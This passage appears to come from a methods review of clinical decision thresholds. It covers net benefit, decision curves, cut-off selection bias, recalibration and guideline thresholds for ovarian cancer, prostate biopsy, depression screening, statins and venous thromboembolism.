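The choice was closer in a British study that recruited 1,242 postmenopausal women with symptoms, 17% of whom had ovarian cancer. RMI with a cut-off of 250 had a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 87%. ADNEX with a 10% threshold raised the sensitivity by 14 percentage points but lowered the specificity by 28.5. In *Risk-prediction models in postmenopausal patients with symptoms of suspected ovarian cancer*, Sundar, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) recommended ADNEX at that threshold as the new standard because it was more sensitive.

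From these figures, each additional cancer that ADNEX found came with eight to ten additional false positives. The number depends on whether 166 women without a clear diagnosis are included, since leaving them out raises the prevalence to 20%. A doctor with a threshold of 10% would accept nine false positives per additional cancer, so would find the two tests about equally good. The trade-off that Wynants and colleagues assumed allows 16, which makes ADNEX clearly better. Higher sensitivity therefore justifies the recommendation only when combined with a judgement about how many false positives are acceptable for each additional cancer found.

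Lowering the ADNEX threshold further, from 10% to 3%, is harder to justify. Medical Republic's *What's the best way to predict ovarian cancer risk?* reports that this change raised sensitivity from 96.1% to 100% but reduced specificity from 58.5% to 30.8%. That is about 30 additional false positives for each additional cancer detected, which might be acceptable if a positive result leads to another scan, but not if it leads to major surgery.

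### Two analyses of the same prostate biopsies

*A Comparison of Decision Curve Analysis with Traditional Decision Analysis* evaluates two models for prostate biopsy on the same men. The first, the PCPT risk calculator, has an AUC of 0.735 and underestimates low risks. The second, which also uses free PSA (one form of the blood marker prostate-specific antigen), has an AUC of 0.774 and is better calibrated.

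In the traditional analysis, the cut-off varies from 2.5% to 25% while the four utilities stay fixed at values that imply a threshold of 10%. The free PSA model had the higher expected utility at most cut-offs, but the PCPT calculator did better at 2.5% and 5%. On the decision curve, where the weight on false positives changes with the cut-off, the free PSA model had a much higher net benefit, and the PCPT calculator was worse than biopsying everyone over much of the range.

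The PCPT calculator probably does well at low cut-offs because it underestimates risk, which partly offsets the error of setting the cut-off too low. If a biopsy is worthwhile only at a risk of at least 10%, a cut-off of 5% with accurate predictions leads to biopsies for men whose risk is too low to justify one. With the PCPT calculator, a man with a prediction of 5% has a true risk closer to 10%.

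The analyses also disagree at a cut-off of 25%, which isn't the threshold implied by the utilities. At that cut-off, the PCPT calculator has a higher net benefit than biopsying everyone on the decision curve, but a lower expected utility.

To use a decision curve, the analyst needs only a range of plausible thresholds. A fuller traditional analysis of biopsy that included low-grade cancers and minor and major complications would require utilities for 12 outcomes. If one model is better across the whole plausible range, the analyst can choose it without settling on an exact threshold, although a doctor still needs one to decide who gets a biopsy.

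The PCPT calculator can also overestimate risk. Van Calster and Vickers, in *Calibration of risk prediction models*, cite a study of men referred for biopsy, 41% of whom had prostate cancer. In this group, the calculator overestimated the higher risks, and using it was worse than biopsying nobody at some thresholds above 41%.

Van Calster and Vickers also re-analysed data on men treated with chemotherapy for testicular cancer. Surgeons often remove the remaining lymph nodes, which does no good if the tissue is benign. The model estimated the probability of benign tissue, so acting on a high prediction would mean sparing a man the operation. They developed it on 150 Norwegian patients, 52% of whom had benign tissue, and tested it on 315 American patients, 27% of whom did. At thresholds from 65% to 90%, using the model was worse than operating on everyone. These thresholds matter most here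 because a surgeon would want to be fairly sure the tissue was benign before leaving it in place. After recalibration, the model was no longer worse than either operating on everyone or operating on no one.

### Does a new marker improve decisions?

Researchers often judge a new marker by the net reclassification improvement. With a single threshold, this is the change in sensitivity plus the change in specificity, so it equals the change in the Youden index. *Evaluation of markers and risk prediction models* (Van Calster, Vickers and colleagues, 2013) reports it for 1,938 women with suspected ovarian cancer, 28% of whom had the disease. Adding CA-125 to a model gave a negative net reclassification improvement but increased net benefit.

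An invented example with the same prevalence, 28%, shows how this can happen. Suppose a marker raises sensitivity by two percentage points and lowers specificity by three, so the index is −0.01. Among 1,000 women, doctors would find 5.6 more cancers and perform 21.6 more unneeded operations. At a threshold of 10%, those operations offset the benefit of finding only 2.4 cancers, which leaves a net gain equivalent to finding 3.2. The index is negative because, at this prevalence, it weights a missed cancer only 2.6 times as heavily as an unneeded operation.

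Significance tests can also make a predictor look more useful than it is. *Added value of cell‐free DNA over clinical and ultrasound information* tested whether fragments of DNA in the blood improve ADNEX. In 526 women, the improvement in fit was statistically significant (p = 0.001 for the version of ADNEX with CA-125). But net benefit at the 10% threshold rose by only 0.002, and doctors would have to test at least 453 women for each additional true positive. The DNA adds some information, but possibly too little to justify the cost of the test.

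### Decision curves and cost curves

Machine-learning researchers sometimes use a cost curve instead of a decision curve. A cost curve plots expected cost, so lower is better. Millard and Flach (2025), in *Evaluating classification performance across operating contexts*, show that decision curves are closely related to one type of cost curve, the Brier curve. Both have the threshold *t* = *H*/(*H* + *B*) on the horizontal axis and use *t* as the cut-off.

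They differ in how they scale the utilities. Net benefit sets *B* to 1 at every threshold, while the Brier curve sets *H* + *B* to 2. If FN and FP are the numbers of false negatives and false positives per person, then

Brier loss = 2[(1 − *t*) × FN + *t* × FP]

net benefit = prevalence − Brier loss/(2(1 − *t*)).

Among the 894 women, the 10% threshold results in 20 missed cancers and 164 unneeded operations, which gives a Brier loss of 0.077. The net benefit is 0.485 − 0.077/1.8, or 0.443, as before. At any one threshold, the model with the lower Brier loss has the higher net benefit.

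The two curves can give different impressions of where a model is most useful. Millard and Flach imagine two models tested on 100 people, half of whom have the event. At a threshold of 10%, model B finds ten more cases than model A, with the same number of false positives. At 90%, it finds the same number of cases with ten fewer false positives. Model B's Brier loss is 0.18 lower at both thresholds, but its net benefit is 0.10 higher at 10% and 0.90 higher at 90%. In the net benefit calculation at 90%, one false positive offsets nine true positives, so avoiding ten false positives is equivalent to finding 90 more cases.

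Millard and Flach conclude that differences in Brier loss can be compared across thresholds but differences in net benefit cannot. This is true if *H* + *B* is the same at every threshold. If patients agree about the benefit of treating a cancer and differ only about the harm of an unneeded operation, *B* is the same at every threshold and net benefit is the better scale. The choice of scale matters little for ovarian tumours, because the factor that converts a difference in Brier loss to a difference in net benefit rises only from 0.53 to 0.83 between thresholds of 5% and 40%. At a threshold of 90%, the factor is 5.

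Millard and Flach also suggest adding a second line to the decision curve, showing the net benefit of the best possible cut-off at each threshold. The gap between the lines is the most that recalibration could gain. For the 894 women at a threshold of 10%, the best cut-off gives a net benefit of 0.446, so the gap is 0.003, or three true positives per 1,000 women. Recalibration achieved about half of this gain. The upper line somewhat overstates the achievable net benefit because it uses the patients' own outcomes to choose the cut-off.

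### Assumed costs and unobserved outcomes

None of these comparisons tests the costs themselves. Wynants and colleagues acknowledge that reliable data on costs and benefits are rarely available, and that figures from one place or period may not apply to another. The cost of 95 for a missed ovarian cancer may be too high if many women below the threshold would still have the tumour removed in a smaller operation. With 55 instead, *B* would be 40 and the threshold 11%. The costs also count a severe complication as equal to a death and leave out delays. Wynants and colleagues suggest a higher cost for false positives where waiting lists for specialists are long. Raising that cost to 20, with the 95 unchanged, would raise the threshold to 20%.

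The patients' outcomes under each rule are also unknown. Researchers know which tumours were malignant because surgeons removed them and pathologists examined the tissue. No one followed women whose cancers went untreated because ADNEX had estimated a low risk. The "deaths and severe illness" in the first table of results were therefore calculated by multiplying the number of errors by an assumed harm per error. The data also leave out women whose doctors monitored the tumour instead of operating, and a model may perform differently for them.

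Using a model can also change the outcomes it predicts. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that a model can harm patients even if it still discriminates well or is well calibrated after doctors start using it. For example, if doctors withhold an effective treatment from patients with poor predicted survival, more of those patients will die, and the predictions will look accurate. To find out whether a threshold improves health, researchers would have to treat comparable groups of patients under different rules and follow their outcomes.

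## Simulations of thresholds estimated from limited data

Researchers fit risk models and choose cut-offs using samples, which are often small. To measure how much error this causes, they can draw many samples from a population whose properties they know, apply a method to each sample and compare the results with the true values.

### Why a searched cut-off looks too good

Researchers usually find the cut-off with the highest Youden index by calculating the index at every score in their sample. Each calculated value is the true index plus a chance error. The highest value tends to have a positive error, so on average it overestimates the true index at that cut-off.

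This happens even with a useless test, whose true Youden index is 0 at every cut-off. If a study has *n* sick and *n* healthy people and no tied scores, the highest index in the sample is on average

(4ⁿ/*C* − 1)/(2*n*),

where *C* is the number of ways to choose *n* people from 2*n*. With 10 people in each group, the useless test appears to have an index of 0.23. With 100 in each group the figure is 0.08, and with 500 it is 0.04.

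The cut-off with the highest index also varies from sample to sample, because the true index changes little around its peak. In the example with normally distributed scores whose means are 1.5 apart, the true index peaks at 0.55 for a cut-off of 0.75 and is still 0.53 for cut-offs of 0.5 and 1. In a sample of 100 people, 10 of them sick, each sick person flagged adds 0.10 to the index. One sick person scoring 0.6 instead of 0.4 can therefore outweigh the true difference in the index between cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.75.

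The estimated cut-off gets closer to the best one only slowly as the sample grows. At a small distance *d* from the best cut-off, the true index is lower by an amount proportional to *d*². The chance error in comparing the two cut-offs is proportional to √(*d*/*n*), where *n* is the number of patients, because it comes only from people who score between them. The search can easily pick the worse cut-off when this error is at least as large as the drop in the index, which happens up to a distance proportional to 1/∛*n*. Halving the typical error in the cut-off therefore takes about eight times as many patients.

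### Depression questionnaires

*Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection* (Leeflang, Moons and colleagues, 2008) examines the size of this bias and possible ways to reduce it. Most early studies used artificial scores, but *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* (Levis, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) uses real answers to the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire.

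The researchers pooled 100 studies with 44,503 participants, 10% of whom had major depression according to a diagnostic interview, and treated the participants as a complete population. In this population, the Youden index was highest at a cut-off of 8, with a sensitivity of 80.4% and a specificity of 82.0%. They then drew 1,000 samples of each of four sizes and found the best cut-off in each sample. The next table gives the average errors in percentage points. The last column is the sum of the other two.

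| People per sample | Sensitivity too high by | Specificity too high by | Youden index too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.4 | 0.6 | 7.0 |
| 200 | 4.9 | −0.3 | 4.6 |
| 500 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.8 | −0.6 | 1.2 |

Most of the error is in sensitivity because a sample of 100 contains only about 10 people with depression. The last column understates the problem because it compares each sample's result with the accuracy of a cut-off of 8 in the whole population. Most samples chose a different cut-off, which must have a lower Youden index in that population than 8 does.

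With 100 people, the chosen cut-offs ranged from 2 to 21, and only 45% were between 7 and 9. With 1,000 people they ranged from 5 to 11, and 79% were between 7 and 9. When the researchers fixed the cut-off at 8 in advance, the average error was less than one percentage point at every sample size.

An earlier study of the same design, *Data-driven methods distort optimal cutoffs and accuracy estimates* (2021), used 13,255 people who had answered a questionnaire on depression after childbirth. The chosen cut-offs ranged from 5 to 17 in samples of 100. According to Levis and colleagues, the range narrowed to 8 to 13 in samples of 1,000, and the error in sensitivity fell from 7 percentage points to 1.

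Real studies are usually near the small end of this range. Levis and colleagues cite a review of 172 studies of depression questionnaires with a median of 194 participants, about 20 of them depressed. In 76% of the studies, the best cut-off differed from the standard one, and in 40% of those, the researchers recommended their own cut-off for their population. Chance alone produced a range of best cut-offs in samples of 100 at least as wide as the range in the 100 PHQ-9 studies, which was 3 to 18. Many researchers who recommend their own cut-off believe instead that their patients differ from other people's. Chance may not explain all of the differences between the real studies, because they used different diagnostic interviews. An earlier analysis of the same data found a best cut-off of 10 with one type of interview and 8 with another.

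### Reducing the bias

The simplest remedy is to choose the cut-off before looking at the data. If researchers need the data to find one, they can measure its accuracy in a separate group of patients. This removes the bias but requires a large study. Splitting a typical sample of 194 in half would leave about 10 people with depression for measuring sensitivity, and the 95% interval around a sensitivity of 80% would extend about 25 percentage points either way.

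Bootstrapping uses all the patients both to choose the cut-off and to test it. Researchers draw a new sample from the original one, with replacement, and search it for the best cut-off. They apply that cut-off to the original sample, where it usually does worse. They repeat this a few hundred times and subtract the average drop from the accuracy they first found in the original sample. This corrects the reported accuracy but does not change the cut-off.

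Researchers can make the cut-off more stable by fitting a smooth curve to the scores in each group and calculating the cut-off from the curves. de Paula and colleagues tested this with six pairs of artificial distributions and 2,000 samples of each size. When the two groups were moderately far apart, the typical error in the cut-off fell from 0.064 with 200 people to 0.029 with 1,000, on a scale where each group had a spread of about 1. When the groups were closer together, it fell from 0.100 to 0.042. Halving the error takes four times as many people with this method, compared with eight times as many with a direct search.

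These results are favourable to the method because de Paula and colleagues fitted the same family of curves they had used to generate the scores, whereas nobody knows the right family for real data. In their analysis of coronavirus antibodies, the Youden cut-off for one antibody was 211 when calculated from fitted curves and 468 when they searched the data directly. For another, the two methods gave 191 and 140. *Optimum binary cut-off threshold of a diagnostic test*, a simulation study from 2014, found a similar trade-off. A method based on fitted distributions gave the most stable cut-offs, but they were consistently too high unless the two groups were well separated. Searching for the highest Youden index gave the smallest bias but more variable cut-offs.

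Levis and colleagues also ask researchers to publish the accuracy of every cut-off. Many studies report only the cut-offs that did well in their own sample, which distorts later meta-analyses.

### Over- and underestimated risks

A threshold derived from utilities doesn't require a search, because *t* depends only on *H* and *B*, but decisions based on it can be poor if the predicted risks are miscalibrated. Van Calster and Vickers simulated several types of miscalibration, and Hoessly (2026) explains two of their results in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*. Overestimating risk can make a model worse than treating nobody when the threshold is above the prevalence, and underestimating risk can make it worse than treating everybody when the threshold is below the prevalence.

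The next table shows how the size of the error affects net benefit, using the normally distributed scores with a prevalence of 10%. A model multiplies everyone's true odds by a constant, and doctors compare the resulting risk with an unchanged threshold. Net benefit is in true positives per 1,000 people.

| Predicted odds | *t* = 5% | *t* = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 8 times too high | 58 | −27 |
| 2 times too high | 68 | 29 |
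| Correct | 70 | 36 |
| 2 times too low | 67 | 31 |
| 8 times too low | 42 | 11 |
| No model: treat everybody | 53 | −125 |
| No model: treat nobody | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 5%, doubling or halving the odds lowers net benefit by only two or three true positives per 1,000. At 20%, doubling the odds lowers it by seven per 1,000, or about a fifth. Only the eightfold errors in the direction that Hoessly describes make the model worse than having no model.

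Errors of this size do occur. When an event is rare, machine-learning researchers often add extra copies of cases with the event to the training data, which inflates the predictions. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, a 2026 study of heart complications in children with Kawasaki disease, did this, and its model predicted about 18 times as many events as occurred. Adding a constant to everyone's log-odds made the predicted and observed totals equal, but there were so few events that the 95% interval for their ratio ran from 0.5 to 2. The model still overestimated the highest risks, and at thresholds above 28%, using it was no better than treating nobody.

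Miscalibration matters less when comparing models than when using them. *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* found that poor calibration in individual cohorts lowered each model's net benefit but had little effect on the difference in net benefit between models that were miscalibrated in similar ways.

### Recalibrating around the threshold

The standard method, logistic recalibration, fits an intercept and a slope to local data. The intercept moves everyone's log-odds up or down, and the slope stretches or compresses them. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* explains that a slope below 1 means the original predictions were too close to 0 or 1.

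An intercept and a slope can't correct every error, so Mishra and colleagues proposed two methods that concentrate on the region around the threshold. Weighted recalibration gives more weight to patients whose risk is close to *t*. Constrained recalibration first estimates the highest net benefit that any rescaling could achieve. It then chooses the best-fitting intercept and slope from the pairs whose net benefit is within one standard error of that maximum.

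The simulations tested the methods on four kinds of miscalibration, using a threshold of 30% and local samples of 500 to 10,000 people. The results were measured in a separate group of a million people. The next table gives net benefit divided by prevalence, so a perfect model would score 1.

| Error in the original risks | Original | Standard, 500 people | Constrained, 500 people | Standard, 10,000 people | Constrained, 10,000 people |
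|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too low near *t*, too high elsewhere | 0.430 | 0.446 | 0.458 | 0.457 | 0.501 |
| Too low everywhere | 0.475 | 0.510 | 0.524 | 0.511 | 0.525 |
| Too high near *t*, too low elsewhere | 0.440 | 0.459 | 0.475 | 0.449 | 0.503 |
| Too high everywhere | 0.282 | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.422 | 0.431 |

When the predicted risks were too high everywhere, standard recalibration achieved most of the possible gain with only 500 people. When the error near the threshold was in the opposite direction to the error elsewhere, standard recalibration did little, and increasing the sample to 10,000 barely helped. Weighted recalibration was almost as good as constrained recalibration with 10,000 people, but hardly better than standard recalibration with 500.

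Both new methods improve calibration close to *t* but worsen it far from *t*. They suit a guideline with one threshold, but would be a poor choice for the clinicians who disagreed about ovarian tumours.

Mishra and colleagues also recalibrated the older American heart-risk equations for 538 Black men in a cohort study. The equations predicted an average ten-year risk of 12.5%, but only 7.1% of the men had an event. At the 7.5% threshold for statins, the original equations had a standardised net benefit of 0.175. After a bootstrap correction, the figure was 0.165 with standard, 0.211 with constrained and 0.295 with weighted recalibration. The correction changed the constrained method's figure most, from 0.274 to 0.211, because that method searches the data for a high net benefit. With only about 38 events, the 95% interval for the weighted method ran from 0.01 to 0.58, so we can't tell from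 these data which method is best. In the full group of 4,830 people, standard recalibration was already close to the best possible result.

### Posterior means and plug-in predictions

When a model comes from a small sample, doctors can act on the posterior mean risk instead of the plug-in prediction. Sadatsafavi and Riley measured the gain from doing so using a trial of 40,830 heart attack patients, 7% of whom died within 30 days. They drew 500 samples at each of three sizes (250, 500 and 1,000 patients), fitted a model with seven predictors to each sample, and tested it on the patients left out of that sample.

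They expressed the gain as an equivalent sample size. For each prior, they estimated how the net benefit of plug-in predictions rises with the number of patients, then found the number at which it would match the net benefit of the posterior mean. The Jeffreys prior in the next table pulls predictions mildly towards 50%. The log-F prior limits how strongly each predictor can plausibly affect the odds, and the strength of the Gaussian prior is set from the data.

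| Prior | 250 patients, *t* = 2% | 250 patients, *t* = 10% | 1,000 patients, *t* = 2% | 1,000 patients, *t* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 520 | 273 | 1,392 | 1,067 |
| Jeffreys | 327 | 266 | 1,132 | 1,134 |
| Log-F | 401 | 338 | 1,120 | 1,157 |
| Gaussian | 295 | 308 | 1,078 | 1,148 |

With a flat prior, 250 patients and a threshold of 2%, using the posterior mean instead of plug-in predictions helped as much as more than doubling the sample. But the plug-in predictions were so poor here that treating everybody would have been better than using them. Switching to the Jeffreys prior while keeping plug-in predictions achieved about four fifths of the same improvement, so a researcher who already uses a sensible prior has less to gain from using the posterior mean.

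The gains also look smaller when expressed in patients than in sample sizes. At the 2% threshold, the gain from using the posterior mean with a flat prior was equivalent to about 3 extra true positives per 1,000 patients when the model was developed on 250 patients, and 0.2 when it was developed on 1,000. With the Jeffreys prior, the gain fell from 0.5 to less than 0.1.

In a second set of simulations, Sadatsafavi and Riley generated artificial patients under 81 designs. They varied the prevalence (5%, 15% or 30%), the numbers of predictors in the true and fitted models, and the number of events per predictor (2.5, 5 or 10). They set the thresholds at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of true risk. With the Jeffreys prior and 2.5 events per predictor, using the posterior mean was equivalent to having 56% more data at the lowest threshold and 14.5% more at the middle one.

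At the highest threshold, the gain became a small loss with all four priors and at all sample sizes. With the Jeffreys prior, the loss from using the posterior mean was about as large as the loss from reducing the events per predictor from 2.5 to 2.2. One likely reason is that averaging moves predictions towards 50%, which raises most of them when the event is uncommon, and overestimation does more harm at high thresholds. Averaging doesn't seem to make the loss unavoidable, because a fully Bayesian model, which the researchers fitted without the approximations they used for the others, had the highest net benefit at that threshold. The posterior mean is guaranteed an advantage only on average over the prior, and none of the four priors matched the distribution from which the researchers drew the true effects.

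### Errors that more data does not remove

More data brings a searched cut-off closer to the population's best Youden cut-off, and its apparent accuracy closer to its true accuracy, but doesn't change the cost ratio that the index implies. For the normally distributed scores at a prevalence of 10%, the best cut-off is 1.29 if *H*/*B* is 1/4. A sampling error of 0.25 either way loses about 2 true positives per 1,000 people. Using the Youden cut-off of 0.75 loses 10, even if the researcher knows it exactly. Any cut-off between 0.75 and about 2 would be better than that, so an estimate based on the right costs can be quite imprecise and still be the better choice.

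A limit on the false-positive rate behaves the same way. If researchers set a cut-off for a 5% rate using 90 healthy people, the real rate will typically be off by about 2.3 percentage points. With 900 people, the typical error is 0.7 points. The larger sample doesn't change the threshold that the limit implies, whether or not anyone would choose that threshold.

For utility thresholds, more data reduces the random error in a model's coefficients but does not correct a wrong *H* or *B*. Local outcome data can correct miscalibration if the recalibration formula is flexible enough, but the standard formula was not in two of Mishra and colleagues' four examples.

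Posterior means and plug-in predictions converge as the sample grows, but if the model leaves out an important predictor, they converge to the same wrong risks, and the uncertainty intervals don't reflect this error. In Sadatsafavi and Riley's artificial data, 95% intervals contained the target value 92% to 96% of the time on average, but when the fitted model was wrong, the target was the best prediction that model could make, not the patient's true risk.

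### What the simulations leave out

All of these simulations test a rule on people from the same population as the sample used to derive it, but a hospital usually applies a rule to later patients or to patients elsewhere. Mishra and colleagues note that a well-calibrated model can become miscalibrated over time, and they advise looking for the cause before recalibrating. For example, if a laboratory has changed how it measures a marker, correcting the measurement is better than rescaling everyone's estimated risk.

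In many simulations, half of the people also have the disease. De Paula and colleagues used this split, and so did *Impact of Methodological Assumptions and Covariates on the Cutoff Estimation* (2025), which lists it as a limitation. Simulations with equal groups don't show the problem Levis and colleagues found, which is that a study of reasonable size can contain very few people with the disease.

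The simulations also assume that doctors follow the rule. In the example with *H*/*B* of 1/4, the best cut-off has a net benefit of 36 true positives per 1,000 people. If doctors ignored 30% of the recommendations to treat, regardless of the patient's risk, the net benefit would fall to 25, a slightly larger loss than from using the Youden cut-off. If they overrode the rule because they knew something relevant that the score left out, the net benefit might rise.

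## How thresholds and their utilities are set in practice

Researchers who test a risk model usually publish how well it ranks patients, but not what would happen at a particular threshold. *ROC curves for clinical prediction models part 1* (Verbakel, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 86 studies that tested medical models on new patients. Fifty-two printed a ROC curve with no thresholds marked, and only one marked several. Another 27 gave the AUC without a curve, and six gave neither.

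Readers can easily overrate a model when its ROC curve has no thresholds marked. Verbakel and colleagues tested a model with an AUC of 0.77 that predicts whether men treated for testicular cancer still have tumour tissue in their lymph nodes. At a threshold of 20%, which earlier researchers had considered reasonable, the model would have spared surgery for about 13 of the 180 men with benign tissue and missed about 4 of the 370 with tumour. Since a missed tumour counts as much as four unneeded operations at that threshold, the model was no clear improvement on operating on everyone.

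Machine-learning researchers often apply a threshold without saying why they chose it. Flores and colleagues used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to record how 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences evaluated yes-or-no predictions. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of the conferences, where more than half of the papers used it. At the third, on health, the AUC was more common. Fewer than 15% of papers used the Brier score. These counts are approximate because the language model may have misread some papers, and the published error bars don't account for that. Flores and colleagues point out that using accuracy to judge predictions for criminal sentencing treats wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad.

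Some researchers calculate net benefit but choose a cut-off by another rule. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting postoperative peritoneal metastasis in gastric cancer with serosal invasion*, developed a model to predict whether stomach cancer will spread to the lining of the abdomen after surgery. Doctors can try to prevent this with chemotherapy inside the abdomen, which is expensive and can cause serious infections. At all thresholds below 67%, using the model had a higher net benefit than treating everyone or treating no one. Chen and colleagues then picked a cut-off by the Youden index. They report a maximum index of 0.3913, but their sensitivity and specificity, both about 82%, give an index of 0.65. The 0.3913 is more likely the cut-off, a predicted risk of 39%. That would fit the prevalence of 39.9% in the same patients, since the Youden cut-off is close to the prevalence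 when a model is calibrated.

A 39% cut-off implies that treating one patient whose cancer would have spread is worth about one and a half unneeded courses of chemotherapy. The decision curve doesn't support this ratio or any other, because each doctor still has to choose a threshold. Among the 145 patients in the validation group, the 39% cut-off selected 35 of the 43 whose cancer spread and 40 of the 102 whose cancer did not. For a doctor willing to give nine unneeded courses per patient correctly treated, treating all 145 would have been slightly better than using the 39% cut-off.

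### Preventing breast cancer

Guideline committees have to choose a specific threshold. In the United States, doctors use a calculator from the National Cancer Institute to estimate a healthy woman's risk of breast cancer over the next five years. Dominitz and Manski cite two thresholds for this risk. In 2009 the American Society of Clinical Oncology recommended considering a preventive drug above 1.66%, and the National Comprehensive Cancer Network now recommends some form of preventive treatment above 1.7%.

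A threshold risk of 1.66% is odds of 1 to 59. If the threshold were set by expected utility, the benefit of treating one woman who would otherwise develop cancer would equal the harm of treating 59 who would not. This benefit is an average that includes women who get cancer despite the drug. If the drug prevented half of all cancers, about 120 women at the threshold would have to take it to prevent one.

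That could be reasonable for a drug with mild side effects, but Dominitz and Manski found no explanation of the 1.7% in the guideline's documentation. They also found it curious that the threshold is the same for every woman, since age and other illnesses may change the harms and benefits. At such low risks, the threshold is almost proportional to the harm. If side effects were twice as bad for an older woman and the benefit were the same, her threshold should be 3.3% instead of 1.66%. Their literature search suggested that people who set thresholds in practice have seldom used Pauker and Kassirer's formula.

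### Statins

The old American statin threshold of 7.5% implies a ratio of 12 to 1. *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* (Cook, 2018) points out that whether this ratio is appropriate depends on the effectiveness, costs and side effects of the available treatments. The US Preventive Services Task Force chose a threshold of 10%, which implies a ratio of 9 to 1. A doctor writing for MDedge calls both thresholds arbitrary and says they come only from opinion.

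The ratio of 12 to 1 also depends on the old risk equations being calibrated. According to ConsultantLive, Khan and colleagues calculated that a threshold of 4% on the newer PREVENT equations would make about as many adults eligible as 7.5% on the old ones. If both sets of equations rank people in nearly the same order and PREVENT's risk estimates are accurate, the old threshold implied a ratio of about 24 to 1. The 2026 guideline's 5% threshold for recommending statins is therefore stricter than the old 7.5%, while its 3% threshold for considering them is looser.

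Thresholds are also hard to compare when models predict different outcomes. *Interpretation of CVD risk predictions in clinical practice* compared a Framingham model, which predicts many kinds of cardiovascular event, with the older American equations, which predict fewer. People with an average risk of 10% on the Framingham model had an average risk of 3.9% on the American equations. The threshold for a narrow outcome, such as heart attacks and strokes, should usually be lower than the threshold for an outcome that includes milder events, because the average event in the narrow outcome is worse.

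Guideline Central gives three reasons for the new thresholds. Two of them, PREVENT's lower risk estimates and the similar number of adults eligible, only support converting an old threshold to a new scale. The third is that the benefit exceeds the potential harm once risk reaches about 3%, based on the following figures for ten years of treatment.

| | Reduction in cardiovascular risk | People treated per new case of diabetes | Risk at which events prevented equal diabetes cases caused |
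|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate-intensity statin | 35% | 100 | 2.9% |
| High-intensity statin | 45% | 33 | 6.7% |

The guideline rounds the last column to 3% and 7%. At these risks, the benefit equals the harm only if a heart attack or stroke is exactly as bad as a new diagnosis of diabetes and statins have no other drawbacks. If a heart attack or stroke is twice as bad as a diabetes diagnosis, the threshold for a moderate-intensity statin falls to 1.4%. If 200 people taking a pill every day for ten years is also as bad as one heart attack or stroke, the threshold rises back to 2.9%. The guideline's comparison is therefore a weak argument for a 3% threshold, although that threshold may be sensible.

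The 7% figure compares a high-intensity statin with no statin, although most patients could take a moderate-intensity one instead. Moving from moderate to high intensity removes another 10% of the original cardiovascular risk and causes about two more cases of diabetes per 100 people. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the move is worthwhile only for patients whose cardiovascular risk is about 20% or more. Khan and Eaton's summary recommends high intensity from 10%. Counting a cardiovascular event as twice as bad as diabetes would justify the 10% threshold, but would also lower the moderate-intensity threshold to 1.4%.

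The harm is also unevenly distributed. The guideline says that nearly everyone who develops diabetes from a statin already had prediabetes. Suppose a third of patients have prediabetes and all the new cases occur among them. Three in every 100 of them would then develop diabetes on a moderate-intensity statin, and the guideline's method would set the threshold for patients with prediabetes at 8.6%. The threshold for everyone else would depend only on the statin's other drawbacks.

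The new guideline also lists statins as reasonable for some people aged 30 to 59 whose ten-year risk is below 3% but whose 30-year risk is at least 10%. Partly for this reason, nearly 25 million more American adults are eligible, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026). But *Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations* applied the guideline to an American cohort and found slightly fewer statin recommendations when doctors don't fully consider additional risk factors. The medical reference publisher EBSCO notes that the lower thresholds are based mainly on a large meta-analysis, not on new trials.

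Khan and colleagues accept that the benefit is more marginal at risks between 3% and 5%, where statins would prevent fewer than two events per 100 people in ten years. They still argue that expanding eligibility could prevent the most disease, because statins are safe and cost-effective. European guidelines instead vary the threshold with age. In a table in *Lipid management and cardiovascular risk assessment*, the high-risk category starts at 2.5% for people under 50, 5% for those aged 50 to 69 and 7.5% for those aged 70 or over. Lower thresholds make sense for younger people if they have more years of life to gain.

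*K-CVD as the Best-Calibrated ASCVD Risk Equation Among Three Country-Specific Equations*, a study of 9,532 Chinese adults, recommends considering thresholds of 1% to 2%. Only 1.2% of the participants had an event, and all three equations had a negative net benefit at thresholds of 5% or more. The study attributes this to thresholds above the event rate, but a calibrated model's net benefit would not be negative even there. The more likely cause is that the equations overestimated risk among the people they placed above the threshold, so they need recalibration. A low event rate does not by itself justify treating someone whose risk is 1.5%.

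### Asking people for the ratio

Researchers can ask doctors how many people they would treat to prevent one bad outcome. *What constitutes high risk for venous thromboembolism?* (Mittman, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used this method for blood clots in hospital patients. Heparin injections prevent about 46% of clots but increase bleeding. Guidelines recommend them for high-risk patients but don't define what risk counts as high.

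The researchers surveyed 214 doctors at Cleveland Clinic hospitals about what probability of a clot they would consider high risk. The median answer was 5%, but the answer scale ran from 0% to 10%, so some doctors may have chosen a value near the middle. The probability that doctors consider high risk may also differ from the probability at which they would be willing to treat.

A second question, which had no scale, asked for the largest number of patients the doctors would treat to prevent one clot. The median answer was 50. To convert this to a threshold, Mittman and colleagues divide 1 by the number of patients and then by 0.46, because heparin prevents only some clots. This gives 4.3% for 50 patients. They report 5.4%, which corresponds to 40 patients, so either the published median or the published threshold may be wrong.

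The doctors disagreed widely. The middle half of the answers ran from 20 to 100 patients, which implies thresholds from 10.9% down to 2.2%. A few answers made little sense. Even if every patient were certain to develop a clot, doctors would have to treat more than two to prevent one, so anyone who answered 1 either misunderstood the question or would never give heparin. Clinicians' thresholds for ovarian surgery also varied widely, from 5% to 40%. Neither range shows how far patients, who receive the injections and suffer the clots, would agree with their doctors.

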